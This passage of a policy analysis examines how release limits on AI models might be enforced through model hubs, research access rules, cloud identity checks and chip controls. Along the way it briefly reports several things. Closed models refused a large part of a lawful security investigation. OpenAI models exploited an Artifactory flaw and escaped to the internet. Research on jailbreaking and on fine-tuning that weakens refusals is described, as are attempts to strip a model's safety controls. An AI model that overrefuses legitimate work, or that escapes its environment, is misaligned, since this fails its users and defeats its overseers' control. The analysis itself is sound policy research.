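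A hub would wrongly block fewer harmless models if it screened fewer models. Very capable language models currently take up a lot of storage, so the hub might check only its 5,000 largest repositories.

| What the hub screens | Covered models caught | Covered models missed | Harmless models flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 3 million models | 297 | 3 | about 30,000 | 1% |
| The 5,000 largest, if they include all 300 covered models | 297 | 3 | 47 | 86% |
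| The 5,000 largest, if they include only 200 of the covered models | 198 | 102 | 48 | 80% |

The last row is more realistic, because covered models do not all stay large. A model with 800 billion weights takes up about 1,600 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 400 at 4 bits, so a 500-gigabyte size limit would let the compressed copy through. It could also let through a smaller model trained on a covered model's outputs, or an adapter, which is a small file of changes that a user applies to a model they already have. The narrower screen spares almost 30,000 harmless models, but it would miss many of the derivatives that an ancestry rule is meant to catch.

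One existing filter shows how much the result depends on where a hub uses it. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* (NCII means non-consensual intimate imagery) describes a small program that reads requests to edit images and estimates whether they would sexualise the person shown. On a test set of 971 requests, 70 of them risky, the filter was about 99 per cent accurate and had an F1 score of about 0.92. F1 combines the share of the filter's flags that are correct with the share of risky requests it catches.

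Those scores imply about 11 errors. If these are split evenly between missed risky requests and false alarms, the filter catches 92 per cent of risky requests and wrongly flags about 0.6 per cent of safe ones. In a million requests with only 100 risky ones, it would catch 92 and raise about 6,200 false alarms, so fewer than 2 flags in 100 would be correct. On a service where 60 per cent of requests were risky, more than 99 flags in 100 would be correct. According to the model card, real requests will differ from the test set and the filter was trained mainly on English, so both results are probably optimistic.

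No comparable error rate exists for a screen that decides whether an uploaded model exceeds a dangerous-capability limit. Hubs scan uploads for malware, but malware scanners look for instructions that would run on the user's computer when the file opens. A dangerous ability is spread across a model's weights and involves no such instructions, so a hub's success at catching malware is weak evidence that it could screen accurately for dangerous abilities.

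### What copyright takedowns have measured

Copyright enforcement offers the largest body of evidence about wrongful removal. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample drawn from more than 100 million takedown requests, mostly automated, sent to Google's web search over six months. It compared the work each request named with the material it targeted. About 1 request in 25 targeted material that clearly was not the named work. Nearly 30 per cent raised some question about validity, such as possible fair use or a notice too poorly drafted to identify the material.

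A smaller set of requests, about Google's image search, came mostly from individuals and small businesses. About 70 per cent of these were questionable, but the figure fell to just over a third when the researchers excluded one very active complainant. One person can evidently distort a system that acts on complaints.

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they do not show what share of lawful pages Google removed, and a complaint can be "questionable" without being wrong. They are most comparable to the last column of the table above, the share of flags that are correct. They look much better than 1 per cent because the complainants searched where infringement was common.

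YouTube uses a system that compares uploads with a library of copyrighted works. By YouTube's own count, the system made more than 700 million copyright claims in the first half of 2021, nearly all of them automatically. Uploaders disputed about 0.5 per cent of the claims and won about 60 per cent of those disputes, so about 2.2 million claims stood until someone objected and were then overturned. Nobody can tell how many of the undisputed claims were also wrong. Many uploaders had little reason to dispute a claim, because it often diverts a video's advertising income to the rights holder but leaves the video online.

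Evidence from copyright enforcement applies best to exact copies of listed models, which should be easier to judge than songs or films because nobody has to decide about fair use. The copyright evidence probably understates the errors in judging a model's capability, since a copyright reviewer has an original to compare with. Complaints might be less of a problem under a release limit. Copyright owners can send millions of notices at almost no cost, but a government could allow only a public agency to declare a model covered. If rival developers could also file complaints, the copyright record would be a much better guide.

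### The removal of youtube-dl

The best-known wrongful removal of a software tool resembles the hard cases above. youtube-dl is an open-source program that downloads videos from YouTube and many other sites. Journalists and archivists use it to keep copies of evidence, and other people use it to copy music. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, asked GitHub to remove it, arguing that the program circumvented YouTube's copy protection and pointing out that the developers' test code named several copyrighted songs. GitHub took down the project and a number of copies.

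In mid-November the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote to GitHub on behalf of the developers, explaining that youtube-dl obtained videos in much the same way as a web browser and broke no encryption. The developers replaced the test code, and GitHub restored the project a little over three weeks after taking it down.

All three causes of overblocking contributed. The law against circumvention is hard to apply to a program of this kind, GitHub had not examined the technical claim closely enough, and it had more to fear from the association than from the developers. GitHub then changed its procedure. It promised to have engineers and lawyers review every such claim, to leave a project up if the case was unclear, and to put $1 million into a legal defence fund for developers.

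The reversal owed a lot to youtube-dl's fame. A team of lawyers took up the case for free, the press covered it, and GitHub's own customers complained. A fine-tuned model with forty downloads would get none of that help. GitHub's new procedure also depends on such claims being fairly rare, because engineers could not examine 30,000 flags in the same way.

### Evidence that hubs now remove too little

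Recent findings suggest that Hugging Face has the opposite problem and blocks too little. The company's policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine image-editing models behind prominent Spaces, demonstrations that visitors can run in a browser. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain six-word request. Seven returned an undressed version.

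They also used a language model to review the source code of nearly 500 popular Spaces that produce images or video. They found filters on the output in 3 per cent of them and filters on users' requests in none. This method can miss safeguards built into the model itself or into an outside service, though the seven compliant models suggest that there were few of these.

For their last experiment, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and returned only an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model classified 73 per cent as sexual, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture, and 6.7 per cent targeted a minor.

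Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound, because they did not advertise the Spaces as sexual. That may be too confident, since someone who received an error message could have reworded the request and tried again, and each attempt would have counted. It is also unclear how many of the people in the pictures were real. Even so, about 60 per cent of all requests were to sexualise someone, and repeated attempts are unlikely to account for most of them.

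Journalists have found similar gaps. WIRED found pages on Hugging Face promoting undressing services, some of which disappeared after it contacted the company. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the magazine sent Hugging Face a list of the models it had found. By June 2026 the company had removed some or all of the material belonging to the users concerned, but most of their accounts were still open, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

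France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the July findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos, according to Loupia (2026) in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain by 20 August how it reviewed Spaces and how many it had removed. She noted that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards but said it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole site. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a reply.

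AI Forensics answered the technical objection with a prototype. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a program that submits a picture to a Space, then checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face is still recognisable. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time, 83 per cent used a framework that usually lets outside software operate them automatically. The program found several Spaces that could undress people in pictures. Bouchaud and Faddoul admit that their face-matching threshold is arbitrary and that the method misses some celebrity images, and they give no error rate. The prototype only partly answers the company's objection, because testing a Space occasionally is a much smaller job than filtering every request.

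A liable hub could still remove too much, as predicted, because these findings reflect a period in which Hugging Face has so far faced little legal risk over such models. But they show that the present level of removal is a poor baseline. If enforcement made Hugging Face take down the pages that advertise undressing services, it would correct underblocking with almost no harm to lawful users.

The seven models are a harder problem because they are general image editors. More than a quarter of the requests in the experiment were for ordinary jobs such as removing a background. A European Union ban that applies from 2 December 2026 covers AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The seven editors may fall into the second category even though nobody designed them for abuse. A hub could comply by adding a filter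 to each Space, which would preserve the ordinary uses, but a cautious hub might delete the Spaces and perhaps the models too.

A filter on a Space doesn't affect downloaded weights. A release limit applies to the file itself, so a hub has fewer options between hosting a model and removing it.

### Counter-notice, appeal and published lists

Hugging Face lets an uploader contest a copyright removal by sending a counter-notice. According to the site's content policy, as archived by ConductAtlas in August 2026, the company checks whether the counter-notice meets the legal requirements and then gives the complainant 14 U.S. business days to take legal action. For other decisions, the archive's summary lists a complaint to the company and then a certified outside body that settles disputes.

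The procedure suits copyright because a private complainant can go to court. Under a release limit, the complaint may come from an agency, and the dispute will often be about what a model can do. An uploader who has never tested the model for knowledge of pathogens cannot honestly swear that it has none. American copyright law also requires anyone sending a counter-notice to give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, which will deter uploaders who published anonymously or live abroad.

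Few people use such procedures. Many online services told Urban and her colleagues that they received hardly any counter-notices. If developers challenged wrongful removals as rarely as YouTube's uploaders dispute claims, they would contest about 150 of the 30,000 in the hypothetical screen. The other 29,850 models would stay down even if every challenge succeeded. A high success rate on appeal is therefore not very reassuring. It shows that the appeal body is fair to those who reach it, but also that the original decisions were often wrong.

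Appeals work better if they come before the removal. The hub could tell the developer which rule it is applying and what evidence it has, and allow a week for an answer. Anyone can copy the weights during that week, so for a model that may help someone make a weapon, it is more sensible to suspend downloads first and review quickly. If the suspension turns out to be a mistake, the model has been unavailable only briefly. For most other models, a week's notice is much less risky.

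A published list of covered models goes further because it deals with all three causes. The agency decides which models are covered, so hubs do not have to interpret a vague rule. The agency also does the testing, and it has more expertise than a hub. If the law also protects any hub that checks uploads against the list, the hub has nothing to gain from removing anything else. A developer who thinks an entry is wrong can challenge it once instead of arguing with every hub, but a mistaken entry applies everywhere until a challenge succeeds.

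Lists fail mainly by underblocking, because each compressed copy or merge needs its own entry and people can make new ones faster than an agency can test them. This matters less when a few models account for most of the harm. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a small number of models, including the Wan 2 series, whose variants spread largely through a few sites such as Civitai. A short list of original models could therefore address much of the problem, but only if it also covered their variants, and deciding what counts as a variant raises the ancestry problem again. People looking for dangerous models could also use the list to find them.

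The agency could limit overblocking by listing exact files and adding derivatives as it confirms them, while hubs report uploads openly labeled as derivatives of a listed model. Some covered models would stay online for days or weeks. That delay is probably acceptable for an image editor, since it spares tens of thousands of harmless models, but it may not be for a model that could help start an epidemic.

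## Burdens on academic and safety research

When a hub withdraws a model, people who only want its answers can often use the developer's service or a similar model, but many researchers cannot because they need the weights. How much research a release limit would obstruct depends on how many studies need weights and whether models outside the limit would work equally well.

### What weights allow that a query interface does not

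Someone who uses a model through a chat window or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another) receives only its output. With the weights, they can also record the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a request. They can change the model by editing its weights or training it further, and they can run exactly the same file years later.

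*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an experiment that depended on access to models' internals. Researchers in Singapore wanted to make Llama 2 and Mistral models harder to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests they would normally refuse. They examined the models' internal layers, found several that were critical to safe behaviour, and edited those. They then tested the edited models with both jailbreaks and harmless requests. The models resisted the jailbreaks and still did well on the harmless requests.

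The researchers could have attacked the original models and counted the failures through a query interface, but they could not have located the important layers or tested a repair that way. Another group can also check their result on the same Llama 2 file.

Studies are much harder to check when the model is closed. One group that tested ChatGPT's mathematical ability through its website had no official information about which version was answering and could not set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Once a developer retires a version, nobody outside the company can repeat a study of it.

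Some developers let customers retrain a closed model through an interface. In June 2025, OpenAI's service accepted up to 512 megabytes of training data unless the company agreed to more. It offered three training methods with a few adjustable settings and did not give customers access to the model's internals. OpenAI changed the service twice during Miller and colleagues' study, the second time cutting the data limit from one gigabyte.

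Even this limited access can support important safety research. In one study, researchers used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, which made the model worse at refusing harmful requests. Training it on more than 50,000 harmless examples also unintentionally weakened its refusals.

### How much research depends on weights

Miller and colleagues looked for papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight open model families, such as GPT-2, Llama 2 or Qwen, in the title or abstract. They reviewed about 550, taking the most cited first, and found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights (242 after removing duplicates).

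| What the researchers did | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a closed model's interface? |
|---|---:|---|
| Trained the model for a particular task (fine-tuning) | 67% | Partly |
| Examined its internal workings | 27% | Partly |
| Compressed it | 27% | No |
| Modified it in some other way | 16% | No |
| Expanded its general knowledge with much more training | 8% | No |
| Combined it with another model | 8% | No |
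| Tested it on different hardware | 1% | No |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many papers did several of these things. For comparison, Miller and colleagues found 129 papers that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3, and all of them relied on prompting (sending requests and studying the answers). The team needed a separate search to find eight papers in which researchers had retrained a closed model.

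These figures do not measure the share of AI research that needs weights. Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers whose researchers only prompted an open model, and many of the other papers they rejected had mentioned a model without using it. The contrast with closed models also partly reflects researchers' preferences, since those who only need answers may choose a closed model that is stronger and requires no hardware. But the study shows that researchers use weights for many kinds of work that closed interfaces do not permit.

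Universities took part in 87 per cent of the papers. Academics publish more than companies do, which probably explains much of that figure. But universities often lack the money to train such models from scratch, so a team that lost access to open weights could rarely replace them.

Safety researchers have a particular reason to want model weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors with white-box access to a model's weights and activations can attack it more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it, compared with auditors who have only black-box access, meaning they can only query it. The paper also argues that auditors should see training data, code and the developer's internal test results, which a published weights file does not contain.

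Model N, the earlier example of a model that contains a lot of information about pathogens but refuses to discuss them, illustrates their point. On a black-box test of 100 questions, it would get the same score as a refusing model that lacked the information. An auditor with the weights could briefly train both models to stop refusing and then repeat the test. If N got 80 answers right and the other model got 5, the auditor would know that N's safety depended on refusals that any user could remove.

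Black-box tests are still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as the minimum an auditor needs, and argues that they suit AI systems well because an auditor can easily repeat a query and see how the system would really behave. In one study that Miller and colleagues reviewed, estimating models' confidence from their answers alone did not work significantly worse than using the models' internals.

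Outside access to closed models has improved a little since Casper and colleagues wrote. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), some evaluators now get more time and can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But access is still inconsistent, and evaluators get days rather than weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals as "highly limited" and notes that outsiders depend on the developer's discretion.

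Researchers do not need a developer's permission to examine open weights. A release limit itself, rather than its enforcement, would put anyone who wanted to study a covered model in the same position as today's auditors of closed models.

### Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 intrusion

Open weights can also matter to people who only want a model's answers, if a closed model refuses to give them. In July 2026, closed models would not analyse an attack on Hugging Face's systems because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used GLM 5.2 instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff wanted to reconstruct the attack, identify the passwords and access keys involved, and separate real damage from decoy activity.

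The company did not at first name the closed models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused "a large part" of the work. Presumably they did some of it. Running GLM 5.2 on its own machines also let Hugging Face keep the attack data, including the passwords in it, inside the company. A closed provider could relax its safeguards for a trusted customer, but the customer would usually still have to send it the data.

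OpenAI (2026) partly corroborates this account, writing that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme for defenders.

The case shows that safeguards on closed models can block urgent, lawful work, and that an open model can sometimes do it instead. It does not show how often this happens, or that the investigation would have failed without open weights. Without them, the work would probably have taken days instead of hours, though that delay can matter a great deal when an intruder holds working passwords. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it only advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and it says the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

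A release limit might well have covered GLM 5.2. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that, within weeks of the model's release, security researchers found that it performed about as well as leading American models on tests of finding software vulnerabilities. Meanwhile, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove its safety controls. The ability that made GLM 5.2 attractive to defenders was therefore also a reason to restrict it.

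But analysing a log is probably easier than finding new vulnerabilities. Hugging Face needed a model that would accept the data and run on its own machines, and an older open model might have been good enough. The company does not compare GLM 5.2 with other open models in its account, so the case is weak evidence that defenders need the most capable weights.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Software hosts have struggled for years to separate research from misuse. In March 2021, several groups of hackers, including some working for the Chinese government, were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers through four newly disclosed flaws. Nguyen Jang, an independent security researcher, published a program on GitHub that exploited two of them. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took it down within hours. A spokesperson told Vice that such code has educational and research value, but that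 attackers were exploiting the flaws.

Jang said he wanted to warn people to patch their servers before it was too late. His program did not work as published, but three researchers said it worked after some adjustments. He told Vice he accepted the removal.

Other researchers were angrier, and some accused GitHub of a double standard, according to the security company Malwarebytes (2021), because Microsoft had already issued a patch and GitHub had left up similar code aimed at other companies' products. Malwarebytes itself had some sympathy with Microsoft, since tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched. But Tenable, another security company, argued in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal kept defenders from analysing the code while attackers carried on.

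GitHub removed the program although it acknowledged that the program had research value. Even when a host judges an author's purpose correctly, the decision can be hard because other people may use the same file to do harm.

GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) opened draft rules to public comment in April. The final rules, which *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced in June, explicitly permit code that can be used for both research and attacks. GitHub assumes that people who post such code mean well, but it intervenes when someone uses the site to directly support an unlawful attack, for example by delivering malware to victims.

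In the rare cases when attackers abuse a research file very widely, GitHub's current policy is usually to require people to log in to see the file, and to remove it only as a last resort. GitHub lifts restrictions later where feasible, and owners can appeal. It treats npm, its registry of ready-to-install code packages, differently because people mainly use npm to run code rather than study it.

Under these rules, GitHub mostly doesn't have to examine code to tell research from misuse. It can look instead for signs that attackers are using its site in an ongoing attack. A model hub could adopt some of this approach by requiring a login to access a doubtful model instead of deleting it. It could also set stricter rules for demonstrations that run a model for any visitor than for files that researchers download.

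A hub would rarely detect an attack in progress, however, because people run downloaded weights on their own machines. Temporary restrictions also suit exploits better than models, because an exploit becomes less dangerous as people install the patch, whereas defences in biology, as Amodei points out, take years.

A 2026 dispute suggests that GitHub's policy did not settle the matter. In May, GitHub terminated the account of an anonymous researcher called Nightmare-Eclipse, who had published exploits for Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. GitLab, a rival host, suspended the researcher's account a few days later, according to Cyber Security News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026). *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the researcher claimed to have told Microsoft about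 the flaws first, and that Microsoft gave a different account.

Tom's Hardware found it hard to tell whether the researcher or the company was at fault, and thought the ban did nothing for security because the code was already circulating. Exploits for unpatched flaws are more dangerous than Jang's program, so a stricter response may have been reasonable, but terminating an account is much stricter than requiring a login to access a file.

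### Gates, interfaces and safe harbours

A government could try to spare researchers these burdens by giving them a separate route to covered models or by protecting researchers while they test. The main options differ in what they offer and whom they exclude.

| Remedy | What researchers get | Who qualifies | How long approval takes | Who is likely to miss out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated access to weights | The file itself | Applicants whom the developer or hub approves | Varies with the gatekeeper | Students and independent researchers without an institution behind them; people in excluded countries |
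| Vetted-researcher programme | Permission to test a closed model, sometimes with fewer safeguards | People and organisations the developer selects | Apparently no published figures | People without contacts at the developer |
| Structured access through an interface | Some ability to inspect or retrain the model | Usually evaluators or customers the developer accepts | Apparently no published figures; evaluators may then get only days | Anyone who needs to compress the model, combine it or move it to other hardware |
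| Safe harbour for good-faith testing | Legal protection, but no additional access | Anyone who meets the conditions | No approval needed | People who test systems whose owners have made no such promise |

Gated access preserves the most research, because approved applicants can do any work that the weights allow. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for more advanced models, with some weights perhaps available only to verified users. Meta tried gated access in February 2023 with its first Llama model, considering applications case by case from academics and from researchers in government, civil society and industry. About a week later, someone posted the weights publicly. A gatekeeper that fears such a leak has good reason to prefer large institutions, which can secure the weights and accept legal responsibility for them, over students working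 alone, who can seldom do either.

Excluding whole countries would affect many research teams. About 38 per cent of the papers in CSET's sample had an author in China, and 12 per cent were collaborations between researchers in China and the United States. If a gate had covered the models used in the joint papers and excluded people in China, the team members there could not have worked with the weights. A rule based on nationality, like the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, could also exclude foreign students at American universities.

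Companies' programmes for vetted researchers have a poor record. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) examined companies' practices when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, and called them "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Some programmes did not respond to applicants, who then had to wait or risk losing their accounts by testing without permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by FAR.AI, adds that companies give explicit permission only through selective programmes, which disadvantages researchers without connections to the leading laboratories.

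OpenAI approved Hugging Face for access only after the intrusion. It has invited other defenders to apply, but someone in the middle of an attack cannot wait for a decision. Defenders would need approval in advance, and from several providers if they wanted a choice of models.

Structured access could give researchers much of what they need without giving them the model's weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access, from queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and suggests that privacy-preserving tools could help enable white-box access. Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to give auditors deeper access with little security risk. The operator would have to keep old versions running unchanged to make experiments repeatable.

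Somebody has to build and pay for such an interface. Miller and colleagues note that closed developers have reason to limit access because it protects their intellectual property and revenue. A developer that would have published its weights may not run a service at all. A small laboratory can upload a file for very little, but it might not be able to afford to run a secure research service for years. If a limit stopped that laboratory from publishing, outside researchers might get no access.

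Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that AI companies' terms of service discourage safety testing because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They propose that companies voluntarily commit to protecting good-faith research, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, published a standard safe harbour for AI (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it authorises good-faith testing and promises not to take legal action over it.

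That promise binds only the organisation that makes it. Traditional security researchers also have some protection from prosecutors. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Stanford HAI found that AI safety research lacked comparable protection.

The law imposing the limit would need its own safe harbour, because a company's promise would not help a researcher obtain a covered model or protect a hub that carried one. The safe harbour could, for example, protect a hub that keeps research versions of a covered model behind a login and checks that each user has approval.

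Without such protection, enforcement could harm safety research more than most other work. Safety researchers publish models without refusals, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and collections of jailbreaks. A hub looking for dangerous models could easily flag these by mistake. Researchers who already had the weights might also have to pass an identity check before renting a machine to run them.

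### Whether researchers could use the remaining models

A supporter of release limits can reply that a narrow limit would cover only a few models and that researchers could use the rest. CSET's sample strongly supports this reply. Most of the models in it have between 7 and 70 billion weights, and researchers can probably run them on one processor or a few. All the models in the sample came out by April 2024, so a limit on only the most dangerous models of 2026 would not have affected any of the 258 papers.

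Models can also remain useful long after their release. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, accounts for 49 of the papers. In 2022, university researchers used it to demonstrate a more efficient way of computing attention, the process by which a model relates parts of a text to one another. Other researchers have cited their paper more than 2,000 times, and many have adopted the method. Research on compressing or retraining models often does not need the strongest model available.

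But the sample cannot show what researchers would have done with more capable weights, because they did not have them. Miller and colleagues point out that state-of-the-art models have been closed since GPT-2, and that studying frontier behaviour requires access to them.

Some risks depend on capability. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face first had to find a previously unknown flaw in a program called Artifactory and use it to reach the internet. A much weaker model would have failed at that step. Researchers could still give a weaker model an easier test, with a planted flaw, and observe whether it tried to escape. They could learn something about the tendency to escape, but they could not confirm that a particular safeguard would hold against a model able to find flaws on its own.

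The incident only partly supports the case for open weights. The models were closed, and OpenAI learned what they could do from its own tests, although it did not expect them to escape. Outside researchers might be able to study such models through supervised white-box access, without public weights. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted its own researchers' access to it, so even developers sometimes decide that a model is too risky for ordinary research.

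A narrow limit may also become broader over time. Suppose a government had set the limit in July 2026 just above the best open models, which were then four to seven months behind the closed ones. If the limit stayed there and closed models kept improving, the best open weights would be 28 to 31 months behind by July 2028. The government could raise the limit as defences improved. Developers might also be able to publish stronger models if they could reliably remove the dangerous abilities.

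The reply is therefore convincing for most of the work in CSET's sample, such as making models smaller or adapting them to medicine or other languages. It is much less convincing for research on dangerous abilities and on safeguards for the strongest models. Relatively few people do that research, so a gate could admit many of them without making the weights public. The developer should not choose them alone, because it has an interest in who tests its safeguards.

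## Identity checks at clouds and controls in chips

A hub can block a listed file for everyone without knowing who its users are. But if a limit has exceptions, for approved researchers or for citizens of certain countries, somebody has to check who qualifies. A cloud company that rents out bare machines has to judge the risk from who its customers are, where they are and how much computing power they use. A chipmaker depends on what buyers declare or on data the chip can provide about itself.

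Anyone can download most public weights without giving a name, and someone who runs them at home leaves no record of their questions with a provider. That anonymity has lawful uses. A lawyer may want to search confidential files privately, and a dissident may not want her government to learn what she reads. Both lose some privacy if they must first show a passport, even if nobody turns them away.

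### What a customer check involves

The most detailed American plan for such checks is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. The rule would have required American providers of infrastructure as a service (rented computers on which customers run their own software) and their foreign resellers to set up written customer identification programmes. The law firm Blank Rome compares these programmes to the checks that banks carry out.

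If a start-up in Lisbon wanted to rent one server, the provider would collect its name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it used to access the account, then verify its identity. The duty to verify applied only to foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking, so Americans would have had to answer that question too.

Next the provider would look for the start-up's real owner, because registration papers may name only a director. The proposal defined a beneficial owner as anyone who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. If a holding company owns 40 per cent of the start-up, and one investor owns 70 per cent of the holding company, she indirectly owns 28 per cent of the start-up and the provider would have to identify her. If she owned 60 per cent of the holding company, her indirect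 share would be 24 per cent, and the provider would not have to identify her unless she had substantial control of the start-up.

The provider would keep these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Stored identity documents can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had sent them mainly to prove their age.

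The reporting duty would have required a provider to tell the government when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with potential uses in malicious hacking. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable. Officials could infer that awareness from wilful blindness, so a provider could not protect itself by avoiding questions.

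As a last step, a provider that cannot verify a customer has to decide whether to refuse service. The proposal would also have let the Commerce Department restrict or forbid service to particular foreigners or entire jurisdictions.

### Objections to the 2024 proposal, and its fate

The proposal had no minimum size, and the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) points out that it covered free trials. If a check costs the provider $20 and a trial customer pays nothing, the cheapest way to comply is to stop offering trials to foreigners, and perhaps to everyone. Students and hobbyists who use the trials would then lose access even though no one had judged them a risk.

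The proposal also included internal and outside audits, advance government approval of each identification programme, and substantial civil and criminal penalties, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Large cloud providers can spread the expense of compliance over far more customers than small ones can.

Critics also doubted that the checks would work. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a Washington think tank that favours technological innovation, accepts the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argues that the proposed measures would not work. The concern is reasonable because someone preparing a crime has more reason than anyone else to present a stolen identity or rent from a provider outside American reach, while honest customers hand over their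 real documents. The checks would still be of some use, since false papers cost money and leave traces, but much of the loss of privacy would fall on people who pose no danger.

President Trump ordered work on customer identification in January 2021, the day before he left office. The Commerce Department asked for comments that September but did not publish the proposal until January 2024, after President Biden's order on AI had added the duty to report model training. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reporting duty, but the 2021 order gives a separate basis for the identity checks. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final rule appears to have followed.

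### What a chip can reveal

Location checks rely on the speed of signals. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away by fibre, which rules out mainland China but not Malaysia. A slow answer is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because congestion also delays signals. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates location this way.

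Such a check reveals which chip is responding, roughly where it is and whether it is switched on. It does not identify the person renting the chip or show what they are computing. But the cloud company knows the customer's name, so a government with access to both the check's results and the company's records could work out where particular customers' work was running.

Usage limits can reveal more. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers discuss chips that would slow down or stop unless their owners periodically renewed an operating licence. The issuer would learn from each renewal that a particular chip was still in use. If the licence covered a fixed amount of computing, the issuer would also learn how heavily the owner used the chip. It could refuse to renew a suspected smuggler's licence, but it could also refuse for political reasons, so owners would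 depend on its goodwill for as long as they kept the hardware.

Chipmakers could also try to build chips that detect forbidden work. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran it at roughly half speed. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver that lifted the restriction on one card, and by May 2022 mining software could bypass it completely. Ethereum mining was also much easier to detect than a forbidden model would be, because it used one known procedure with a distinctive pattern. A covered language model and a harmless one of the same design perform almost the same operations on different numbers.

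### The November 2026 rule on remote access

American export controls had long stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but they could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted against this practice with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which is a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS filed the text on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

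A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides or will provide a large amount of computing to companies from Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed it.

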